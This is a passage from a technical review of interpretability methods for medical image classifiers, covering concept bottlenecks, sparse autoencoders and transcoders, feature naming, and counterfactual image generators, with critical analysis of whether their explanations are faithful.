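Given these accuracies, the original and the unrefined concept model could disagree on 4% to 26% of the first test set and 1% to 53% of the second. Thapa and colleagues do not report the actual figure, but their chest X-ray results suggest it can be high. The baseline model found only 5% of the consolidations (areas where fluid or pus fills the lung), while the concept model found 71%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 66% of the X-rays with consolidation. The concept model is much better at detecting consolidation, but the reasons it reports consolidation cannot explain why the baseline missed it.

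The chest X-rays also give some idea of how reliable the link between images and words is. In a zero-shot test, a program picks the diagnosis whose name lies closest to the image in the shared space, without any training on labelled examples. The mapped features gave the right diagnosis for 33.3% of the X-rays, compared with 20% for guessing among the five equally common diagnoses. Thapa and colleagues count this as a successful check, since their CLIP baseline scored 33.9%. But a linear head trained on the original features reached 53.7%, so the features contain much more information about the diagnosis than the shared space can match to its name. If the word "edema" is so weakly linked to images of edema, a concept score that relied on the text alone would deserve little trust.

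The full concept model reached 57.0% accuracy, and 59.0% after refinement. It beat the linear head even though its prediction depends on only ten scores, perhaps because the concept labels from the reports gave it extra information. The gain in accuracy does not show whether the scores measure the findings they are named after.

### DDxBasis and exact sums

Huang and colleagues start from the opposite end. Their method learns its concepts from the images and names them afterwards. They use DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned from everyday images without diagnostic labels, and keep it frozen. At each of its 12 layers they add 12 slots, small units that compete for the patches of the image, so that each slot ends up with a region. A gate g_u between 0 and 1 measures whether the region of slot u shows the pattern the slot has learned. The logit for diagnosis k is

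s_k = (sum of g_u W_uk over all 144 slots) + b_k

No weight W_uk is negative, so a slot can only add evidence for a diagnosis. Evidence against melanoma appears as evidence for something else.

A doctor can't weigh 144 concepts at the bedside, so DDxBasis groups them into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles that favour different diagnoses, much as a doctor making a differential diagnosis weighs the findings that separate the candidates. Training divides each concept among the poles in shares that add up to 1, so the axis contributions and the constant b_k add up exactly to the logit. For example, if a concept adds 0.6 to the logit for melanoma and belongs 70% to one axis and 30% to another, the axes receive 0.42 and 0.18. To compare two diagnoses, the program subtracts one set of contributions from the other. One to three axes typically supply 80% of the evidence for the chosen diagnosis,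 compared with 15 to 27 concepts in the ungrouped model.

The table gives balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) in per cent, except for chest X-rays, where it gives AUROC times 100. The bottleneck with a residual used a different frozen encoder, the medical vision-language model MedSigLIP.

| Task | Linear head on DINOv3's last layer | Bottleneck with residual | DDxBasis | Best published specialised models |
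|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 71.1 | 77.9 | 86.1 | 85.3–87.5 |
| Stained blood cells, 8 classes | 96.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 | 98.9–99.0 |
| Unstained white blood cells, 5 classes | 62.5 | 60.4 | 78.6 | none given |
| Bone marrow cells, 21 classes | 59.4 | 67.3 | 80.6 | 71.4–75.7 |
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 75.2 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.3–84.4 |

Much of the gain comes from using every layer. On skin lesions, the sum over 12 layers beat the best single layer by 6.1 points. These results are strong evidence that an additive head need not reduce accuracy.

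The exact sum is no evidence that an axis means anything, because dealing the 144 concepts into six piles at random would also give six numbers that add up to the logit. Huang and colleagues test the meaning separately. On blood cells, one axis put five stages of maturation in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87), although the training labels had merged them into two classes. On skin images, positions along the six axes predicted which structures dermatologists had marked, with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.58 for the diagnosis alone. The axes thus follow some clinical structure, though 0.69 is modest. When the researchers planted a shortcut in the skin images, it ended up mainly on one axis.

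The axes also depend on choices in training. Huang and colleagues train three versions together and add a reward for agreement between them. With that reward, the worst-matched axis correlates at 0.85 or more between versions. Without it, the worst-matched axis correlated at 0.19 in the test they report. They acknowledge that no axis is guaranteed to be a single clinical variable and that clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded test.

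Most importantly, the exact sum describes a head that Huang and colleagues trained. DINOv3 makes no diagnoses, so there was no earlier decision to explain. Suppose a hospital's DenseNet gives a logit of 1.4 for cardiomegaly and a DDxBasis head on the same encoder gives 0.3. The axes will add up exactly to 0.3, but that sum won't explain the DenseNet's 1.4. Training the new head to copy the DenseNet's logits would narrow the gap, but the sum still wouldn't explain any difference that remained. A developer who has not yet deployed a classifier can avoid the problem by deploying the new head.

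### Is the list of findings complete?

A bottleneck without a residual assumes that the listed concepts contain everything the diagnosis needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states this as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that once the true concepts C are known, the image X adds almost no information about the diagnosis Y. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists rarely meet this condition, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that will matter.

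Explaining a classifier already in use requires a different kind of completeness, in which the concepts determine the classifier's output, whether or not they determine the disease. For the cardiomegaly classifier that relies on the portable scanner's mark, a list of every sign of an enlarged heart could be complete for the disease and still omit the main reason for the classifier's score. To catch this omission, someone has to suspect the mark beforehand and add it to the list.

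### Does each score mean its name?

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that a bottleneck can work well with meaningless concepts. Suppose the 1,024 activations vary along only 100 independent directions in practice. Then scores along 100 random directions almost certainly determine the original activations, and a linear head on those scores can reproduce the old head's logit for every image. Its accuracy and fidelity would both be perfect, yet a name such as "irregular streaks" on one of the scores would be arbitrary. In their experiments on everyday photographs, bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

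They then measured how well the scores match their names, using Elements, the collection of computer-drawn shapes, where the true concepts are known. Each of the 36 classes is a combination such as "red striped square". Besides the usual trained head, they used a fixed head that applies the correct rule. The fixed head should work if the scores match their names.

| How the concept scores learned | Accuracy of the concepts | Classification with a trained head | Classification with the correct rule |
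|---|---|---|---|
| From images of the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From images that look different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From labels by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From labels by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained head scored 99% or 100%, so its accuracy did not reveal errors in the concept labels. Random label errors did almost no damage because they cancel out over many images, unlike systematic errors such as reporting a boat wherever there is water. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, and its concept accuracy was as high as 85% only because most concepts are absent from most images.

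Medical bottlenecks run the same risks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned their skin concepts from one image collection and tested the classifier on another. For such cases, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose training a simple model to tell from the activations which collection an image came from. The easier this is, the less one should trust the concept scores. On Elements, this measure correlated with the errors at over 0.9. The check requires no concept labels for the new images.

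Text-based concepts need testing too. Huang and colleagues found that MedSigLIP could recognise only 4 of 30 terms for the shape of bone marrow cells. Even with supervised training, the concept predictor in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) reached a mean AUROC of 0.80 over 11 concepts that radiologists had chosen, and did worse on rarer ones such as consolidation.

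### Information that leaks through the scores

A score can track its concept well and still carry extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and hides the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". In a medical version, the score for consolidation might be 0.81 on X-rays from a portable scanner and 0.79 on others. A reader would take both values to mean "present", but a head with a large weight on that score could use the difference in its prediction.

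Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score gives more information about the diagnosis than the concept's true label does. In leakage between concepts, the score gives more information about another concept than the true label does. Post-hoc bottlenecks fix their concept vectors before training the head, so training the head cannot add information about the diagnosis to the scores. But the encoder has often already learned to separate the diagnoses, and a score computed from its activations can easily include some of that information.

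*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures leakage by comparing two simple classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts and the other from the predicted concept scores, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the predicted scores do better, they are leaking extra information about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead calculates a value for each concept from the extra information its score holds about the label. Both tests need true concept labels, which post-hoc methods are meant to avoid, but a small labelled test set would be enough.

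Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model that blocks all other information loses accuracy and its concepts still can't fully explain the disease. This is a good argument for building useful models but a weaker one for explaining them. A residual predictor also lets in outside information, but in a separate term whose size anyone can report, whereas leakage mixes that information in under the name of a clinical finding.

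Another test is to correct a wrong concept score by hand and see whether the diagnosis improves, as it should if the head uses the concept properly. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) examined this on three collections of breast ultrasound images, using models trained to predict the standard descriptors of a lesion, such as its margin. They measured separately how much corrections worsened and improved the predictions. Training against the worst-case correction reduced the harm, but it reduced the benefit by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were worse overall. Corrections would do no harm in a model that ignored them, so a low rate of harmful corrections is poor evidence that the concepts work as named.

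## Finding the features the network has learned

Concept vectors and most bottlenecks can only test findings that someone has listed in advance, so they miss a cue that nobody suspected, such as the portable scanner's mark. Other methods search the network's activations for patterns that recur across many images and name them afterwards, so in principle they could discover the mark.

### Naming single units

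The simplest candidate for a feature is a single unit, such as grid 317 of the 1,024 that the cardiomegaly classifier averages. An analyst can look at the X-rays that give it the highest values and describe what they have in common. For *DeepMiner* (2018), experts annotated the units of a mammogram classifier in this way. An automatic method compares a unit's activation map with outlines of known findings, but drawing these outlines on medical images is expensive.

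*Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain* (Kim, Ahn and Kim, 2024) replaces the outlines with a vision-language model. Its method, MAMMI, extracts nouns from chest X-ray reports and uses the model to match them to the X-rays that strongly activate a unit. It then labels the unit with every noun that scores above a threshold. In a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH chest X-rays, MAMMI gave more than one noun to 361 of the 1,024 units in the second-to-last layer.

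The paper's peer reviewers raised two objections that apply to unit naming in general. Many medical terms have more than one word, so a list of single nouns can include "effusion" but not "pleural effusion". One reviewer also noted that MAMMI tunes its choice of images by how well the resulting names match the vision-language model's output. This assumes the DenseNet groups images much as that model does. If the DenseNet had learned something odd, the tuning would tend to favour a conventional name for it.

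A unit can also appear to detect a feature by chance. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) describes a unit that seems to detect breast implants, because four of the five mammograms that activated it most contained them. But half of the 84 test images contained implants, so a unit unrelated to implants would have at least four in its top five about 18% of the time. A layer with hundreds of units would have many such units. Four of the unit's five best-matching phrases also mentioned implants, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

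The superposition hypothesis may explain why MAMMI assigned several nouns to each of 361 units. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by encoding each feature as a direction across many units. One unit then responds to several unrelated features, so no single name describes it correctly.

### Factoring the activations

Matrix factorisation looks for directions instead of units. Put the activations into a table A, with one row per image and one column per unit. The method approximates this table as

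A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a direction, and U contains the amount of each direction in each image. In non-negative factorisation, the usual version, none of these numbers can be negative. For example, if an image has the activations (4, 3, 1) and W contains the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the image has 2 units of the first direction and 1 unit of the second. From the activations alone, the program searches for a small set of directions that reconstructs the activations of all the images as closely as possible.

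The directions come without names, so a person still has to look at examples and guess. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order. Their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), chooses the names first and then looks for directions that fit them. It does this separately for each diagnosis:

1. GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 short phrases, such as "bright exudate flecks". A filter removes near-duplicates and phrases that contain the name of the diagnosis.
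2. A program draws a small red circle at one location of an image, and CLIP measures how well the circled image matches each phrase. Repeating this at every location gives one map per phrase. Together the maps form a table S. For medical images, BiomedCLIP takes the place of CLIP.
3. With S fixed, the program finds the non-negative directions W that minimise ½‖A − SWᵀ‖². Here A has one row per location and contains the frozen encoder's activations.
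4. For a new image, W stays fixed and the program finds the non-negative amounts that best reconstruct the image's activations.

The original head then takes the reconstructed activations as input, so LAD still explains the decision of f. Akash and colleagues also measured how often the reconstruction gave the same diagnosis as the original activations, a fidelity check that many bottleneck papers omit. For their retinal classifier, the agreement was 1.000.

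LAD has been compared with FACE, a factorisation method that learns unnamed directions and penalises changes in the classifier's output. The insertion score measures how well performance recovers as the most important concepts are put back, and the deletion score measures how far it falls as they are removed, so higher is better for both.

| Images | Insertion, LAD | Insertion, FACE | Deletion, LAD | Deletion, FACE |
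|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |
| Skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.418 | 0.254 |

LAD leads by a wide margin on the deletion test for retinal images. Akash and colleagues attribute this to retinal disease appearing in small, well-defined areas that phrases can match closely. For macular degeneration, for example, the map for "drusen-like structures" highlighted the yellow deposits that characterise the disease.

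On skin lesions, both methods had low deletion scores. LAD's maps mostly covered the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, and the map for "fluid filled" formed a ring around the edge of a vascular lesion. Removing these concepts barely changed the pigment pattern inside the lesion, and the diagnosis often stayed the same. Akash and colleagues report this as a limitation. They also tried LAD on a vision transformer, where the deletion score was only 0.02, partly because the transformer's summary vector still contained the original information. The maps were also diffuse, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile.

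None of these scores measures whether the names are correct. If someone swapped the labels "drusen-like structures" and "vascular dilation" after the maps were made, every number in the table would stay the same. Akash and colleagues show that the deletion score on ImageNet drops from 0.902 to 0.507 when the program learns the maps instead of fixing them, and they conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. But FACE scored 0.939 without any words, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of fixing the maps. Running LAD with fixed but meaningless maps would separate the two effects.

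LAD also loses much of the advantage of starting from the activations, because a language model given only the diagnosis is unlikely to propose a scanner mark. LAD still has to reconstruct the activations that the mark causes, so it will assign them to whichever of the 25 phrases fits best. The contribution shown next to each phrase is a share of the reconstructed activations, not of the logit, so a concept could rank highly even if the head gave it no weight.

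### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for thousands of directions at once, across all images, but lets only a few of them be active in any one image. It has a small encoder and decoder of its own, which researchers train on the frozen classifier's representation h:

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Each d is the direction of one feature and each z is the amount of that feature. Training minimises

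‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards small amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Many recent versions replace the second term with the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the amounts (3, 0.2, 1, 0.6) become (3, 0, 1, 0).

*Glyph* (2026) applies autoencoders with 8,192 features to medical images, reports and laboratory results. It notes that ordinary top-k autoencoders tend to split broad findings into many narrow ones, so it uses a Matryoshka autoencoder, which averages the reconstruction error over nested groups of features, for example the first 128, then the first 512, and so on up to the full set. The first group has to reconstruct the representation without the other features, so its features tend to be broad.

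A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts the activations at one point in a network from those at another. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction.

If the classifier has a linear head, the features account for part of the logit by simple addition. Write w for the head's weights. Then

s = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + w · (h − ĥ) + constant

Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs a patient's activation as 3 units of feature A and 1 unit of feature B, with logit weights w · d of 0.5 and −0.2. Feature A adds 1.5 to the logit and feature B subtracts 0.2, for a total of 1.3. If the logit is 1.7 and the constant is zero, the remaining 0.4 comes from the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

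The unexplained part of the logit can be large even when the reconstruction is good. If the missing piece of the activation has a length of 0.2 and the head has a weight of 2 along it, the piece adds 0.4 to the logit but only 0.04 to the squared error. Training may not recover such a piece, because doing so barely reduces the error. An explanation built on a sparse autoencoder should therefore report the unexplained part for each patient, as should one built on a bottleneck with a residual. Unlike a bottleneck, the autoencoder keeps the original head, so the sum describes the deployed classifier.

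### Features in CT, MRI and mammograms

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders on image representations from two frozen encoders, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. The images were 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. Ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance and 82.4% of DINOv3's on tasks such as recognising which organs a slice shows.

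These percentages are ratios of AUROCs, so they overstate how much the features recovered. BiomedParse's full representation had an AUROC of 0.907, so ten features reached about 0.80. Ten useless features would have an AUROC of 0.5 and would "recover" 55%. If chance performance counts as zero, the ten features recovered about 73%, which is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536. However, the dataset contains no pathological cases, so the result does not show whether sparse features capture disease.

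The vision-language model MedGemma described 100 features from each network, those most consistent in the organs they responded to, using the images that activated each feature most. In a separate run, MedGemma saw the same images and had to pick the true description from five. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give about 20. The wrong options were randomly chosen descriptions of other features, so MedGemma could often succeed just by telling a brain from a pelvis. And because it saw the same images used to write the description, the test does not show that the description would predict how the feature responds to new images. Wesp and colleagues name evaluation by experts as a key next step.

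BiomedParse and DINOv3 make no diagnoses here, so their features explain a representation, not a decision. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) linked features to a model's estimate of a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. They froze their mammogram encoder, also called Mammo-FM, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on about 1.2 million image patches. To find the features that raise the risk score, they estimated Shapley values by adding the features in random order, recording how much each one changed the score, and averaging over 100 orders.

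To name a feature, they set it to zero, reconstructed the representation, and measured its similarity to each sentence in the patient's radiology report. The sentence whose similarity fell most became the feature's name. In their main example, a patient with a high risk score, the top feature was active over a mass in the left breast. Its name was a sentence about the mass needing more imaging.

The example is convincing, but this procedure returns a sentence for every feature, even one unrelated to anything in the report. The hospital's reports averaged only 32 words, so there were few sentences to choose from. A feature can also be named only after a radiologist has written the report. The autoencoder preserved the information about masses and calcifications well (the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.77 for masses and stayed at 0.95 for calcifications), but this check did not cover the risk score.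 The risk model is a new model trained to copy the scores of an established one, MIRAI. Its AUROC of 0.85 was close to MIRAI's 0.87, but its features cannot explain the cases in which the two disagree.

Some features don't correspond to anything clinical. *Mammo-SAE* (2025), which analyses another mammogram encoder, found that some features lined up well with the outlines of lesions while others responded to the background. Background features could be useful too, since one with a large effect on a score could indicate that the network relies on a shortcut.

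### Five thousand unnamed patterns

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) claim to have found about 5,000 patterns that each have a single meaning, the most claimed for chest X-rays. They trained 100 transcoders to predict the internal activations of a classifier built on BiomedCLIP. Each transcoder has 15,000 features, giving 1.5 million candidates in total, and keeps only the top 32 for each input. After filtering the candidates, they trained a new logistic regression on the remaining patterns to predict five findings, such as cardiomegaly and pleural effusion.

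The most serious problem is that each transcoder takes 512 numbers from the X-ray and another 512 from its radiology report, while the classifier uses only the X-ray. The report input includes the "Impression" section, from which a program extracted the diagnostic labels. A pattern could therefore respond to the word "cardiomegaly" in the report, and the new head could copy the diagnosis from it. The paper calls the new head's accuracy competitive but gives a figure, 0.88, only for the original classifier. In practice, the system also could not run until the report it was supposed to support had been written.

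The number of patterns is also uncertain, because the paper gives 5,000 in one passage and 500 to 1,000 in another. The three filters select for consistency, selectivity and clinical relevance, but none removes duplicates. Since each transcoder trained on a random 95% of the same data, many probably found the same common features. The paper also describes the transcoders' output as 14 numbers in one place, although the activations they are meant to predict have 512.

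Most importantly, the patterns have no names yet. Tang and colleagues sort them into groups such as cardiac (800) and devices (400), and give examples of possible descriptions, such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette". But when the paper appeared, they were still planning to name the patterns with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to ask radiologists to review the explanations for 100 test cases. A doctor would currently see a list of pattern numbers, each with a gallery of ten X-rays. Decomposing a trained diagnostic classifier instead of a general-purpose encoder is a good idea, but the paper does not yet show that it works.

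### Would random directions do as well?

All of these analyses assume that the network organises its information along the directions of these features, and that another equally good autoencoder would find the same features. Good reconstruction and readable descriptions do not guarantee either assumption.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption on language models. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions d they kept at or near random values. To score interpretability, they had one run of GPT-4o-mini describe a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and the best random baseline 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. Random baselines also came close at isolating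 concepts such as sentiment in a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and did as well at editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72), although the 0.69 and 0.73 came from different baselines.

The gap in interpretability is small but may not be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds and estimated that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is reliable on this kind of test.

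The scores of 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing come from the mildest baseline, in which training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This limit still allows a substantial change, since a direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoder still scored 0.69 at isolating concepts, but it explained only 57% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and its editing score was only 0.55. Training therefore does improve the directions, but the experiment undermines the use of readable descriptions as proof that the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

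In their other experiment, they made artificial data by mixing 3,200 known features into activations of only 100 numbers. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, the ordinary top-k type, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This is worrying for medicine, where a rare finding can matter more than a common one. It also means the high reconstruction scores in the CT and MRI study, up to 94% of the variance, are weak evidence that the study found the right features.

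As a control, Wesp and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on BiomedParse with random weights. In some configurations, its features reconstructed the activations about as well as those from the trained network, but their AUROC on the anatomical tasks was only 0.606 to 0.651. This shows that the anatomical information in the features comes from what the encoder learned, not from its architecture or the autoencoder alone.

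The control does not show that the autoencoder found the right directions, because it replaces the encoder and keeps a trained dictionary of features. Korznikov and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the encoder and replacing the dictionary. If BiomedParse's representation contains clear information about the liver, many random directions through it will correlate somewhat with the liver, and the best ten out of 8,192 might correlate quite strongly. An untrained encoder contains little information about the liver, so it would fail with any dictionary. To test whether training the autoencoder matters, one would have to use random directions with the trained BiomedParse and measure how much of the 87.8% remained.

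It is unclear how far the language-model results carry over to images. Korznikov and colleagues looked briefly at CLIP and found that trained features had clearer meanings than random ones in some layers, but many in other layers were ambiguous. They did not test transcoders.

### Would another training run find the same features?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested whether the learned features are unique by training 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

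Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that region differently. In a chest X-ray network, one run might separate small effusions from large ones and another might separate left from right, with both describing the same activations about equally well. A hospital that retrained its interpreter could get different explanations for the same patient, even though the classifier had not changed.

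A developer can reduce this problem by training several autoencoders and keeping the features that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from such features and, after brief further training, reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. But the features that did not reappear were active less than half as often as those that did. If the same holds in medical networks, discarding them could remove some rare findings. CXR-LanIC's 100 transcoders could also be checked for recurring features, but Tang and colleagues use them only to find more patterns.

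### Two features with the same top images

A feature that is real and stable can still get the wrong name, since most naming methods rely on the images that activate it most. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of features that were active in the same places on almost the same set of photographs but stood for different properties. One feature tracked whether a pattern was present, and the other tracked how dense it was. To tell them apart, the researchers turned each feature up or down and used a decoder to draw the resulting image.

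They then measured how well different kinds of evidence convey a feature's meaning. GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation of a feature and had to predict which of two new photographs activated it more. For features of birds in DINOv3, the model was right 62.8% of the time with a written description and 66.3% with the most activating images. Adding images that barely activated the feature raised this to 73.0%, and adding the redrawn images raised it to 74.8%. On everyday photographs, the redrawn images lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%.

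Most medical systems are designed to produce written descriptions of features, but these did worse than the most activating images for every dataset and encoder. Also showing the reader a few scans in which the feature is absent would be an easy improvement.

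## Changed images that change the diagnosis

Counterfactual images show what a whole diagnosis depends on, much as Gu and colleagues redrew photographs to show what a single feature stands for. A generator draws a version of the patient's scan that the frozen classifier scores differently, and the reader compares it with the original. If the cardiomegaly score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when only the heart gets narrower, the classifier depends on the size of the heart. A heat map would show only that something in the area of the heart mattered. The generator edits pixels, whereas Thapa and colleagues edited the concept scores inside a new head.

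### Target, closeness and realism

To draw a counterfactual x′ of a scan x, a program looks for an image that makes this sum small:

(mismatch between f(x′) and the target score) + λ₁ × (distance from x to x′) + λ₂ × (penalty for an unrealistic image)

Each term rules out a useless answer. Without the first term, the program could return x itself. Without the distance term, it could return another patient's healthy X-ray, which differs from x in too many ways to explain anything. Without the realism term, it could add an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern of noise that changes the score but that no reader can see. The explanation depends partly on the researcher's choice of the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which affect how much of the image changes.

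### Moving an image's code along the gradient

Latent shift, which Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, is one of the simplest methods. It needs an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays. This training does not involve the classifier, so one autoencoder can serve many classifiers. Explaining a prediction takes five steps:

1. The encoder E compresses the X-ray x into a code z of 4,608 numbers.
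2. The decoder D redraws the X-ray from z, and the classifier f scores the redrawn image.
3. A program computes the gradient of that score with respect to z.
4. It moves the code along the gradient: z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
5. The decoder draws the new image, x′ = D(z_λ).

A negative λ weakens the features that raised the prediction, and a positive λ exaggerates them. The program searches for the values of λ that lower the prediction by 30% and raise it by 5%, then joins the images between those two values into a short looping video.

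Suppose the code has only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), with a score of 0.80 and a gradient of (0.4, −0.2). With λ = −1, the code becomes (0.6, 0.7), and the score should fall by about 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, to 0.60.

Latent shift relies on a small λ to keep the image close to the original and on the decoder to keep it realistic, with no explicit terms for either. The size of the code therefore matters a lot. Cohen and colleagues found that a large code produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease, while a code that was too small lost details such as the ribs. The larger codes gave maps that overlapped better with radiologists' outlines, even though the videos were worse.

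The decoder also limits what the video can show. Redrawing the X-rays without any shift lowered the score by 0.12 on average when the finding was present and by 0.04 when it was absent. For one classifier, the average score of X-rays with an effusion dropped from 0.54 to 0.32 because the autoencoder had erased something the classifier used.

### Generators that train with the classifier

In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator draws images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator gradually exaggerates the signs of a disease in a patient's X-ray, and its training includes a loss that preserves details such as support devices. They checked the results with clinical measurements, including the width of the heart relative to the chest.

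DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, adapted this approach to skin images. Their generator G receives an image and a target c, which is one of ten score ranges from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. If c₀ is the range that contains the original score, training minimises

(mismatch between f(G(x, c)) and the middle of range c) + 3 × (distance from x to G(G(x, c), c₀)) + (discriminator's penalty)

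For the middle term, the altered image goes back through the generator with the original score as the target. This term rewards changes the generator can reverse, even if they are large. An earlier version of the method used a weight of 100 instead of 3. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight until they could see the changes.

These generators can change several properties at once. StylEx, which Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tries to separate them. It adds an encoder to StyleGAN2, a GAN with thousands of internal settings, and trains the two with the loss

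L = L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × KL(f(x), f(G(E(x))))

L_adv is the usual GAN loss, and L_rec measures how far the redrawn image differs from the original. The last term penalises a redrawn image that the classifier scores differently from the original. Latent shift's autoencoder had this problem.

A program then searches for the settings that affect the classifier's score. It discards 2,048 of the 5,952 settings because they tend to make coarse, unrealistic changes. It raises and lowers each remaining setting by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, and keeps those that often change the score by more than 0.15. Lang and colleagues tuned the cut-off to leave about ten attributes per classifier. Four standard deviations is a large step, so some of the effects may come from values that rarely occur in patients. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) also applied StylEx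 to chest X-rays and added a faster search for the relevant directions.

More recent systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues add noise to a retinal photograph and use the model to remove it. At each removal step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original. *MedDiME* (2026) runs the process on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels to save computing time.

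| Method | Access to the classifier | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | gradients for each explanation | one autoencoder for many classifiers |
| GAN with target scores | gradients throughout training | one week to one month on one graphics card, for each classifier and image collection |
| StylEx | gradients throughout training | 8 days on four specialised chips |
| Diffusion model for retinal photographs | gradients at every step, plus a second classifier | about 1.1 minutes per image after training |

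All four need access to the classifier's internals. DeGrave and colleagues got it for two phone apps by extracting the network from each app's installation file. For another classifier, they had to replace a preprocessing step with an approximation that has usable gradients, so they audited a close copy whose scores correlated at 0.96 with the original's. The developers of several other products declined to share their weights.

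Some generators produce a healthy version of a scan without using a classifier. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* does this from a text prompt. The difference between the original scan and the healthy version may show where the disease is, but it cannot explain a classifier's diagnosis, because the generator did not use the classifier.

### Changes too small to see

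A generator that produces realistic images can still cause the classifier to misdiagnose an image with a nearly invisible change. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to guide their diffusion model in adding diabetic retinopathy to images of healthy retinas, the added lesions were hardly noticeable.

They therefore trained a second, adversarially robust classifier, which learns to give the same answer when an image contains a small perturbation designed to mislead it. Its gradients produced clearly visible haemorrhages and microaneurysms, but the robust classifier was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4% compared with 80.7% for the ordinary one. Their solution, cone projection, starts from the robust classifier's gradient and limits the angle between it and the ordinary classifier's gradient.

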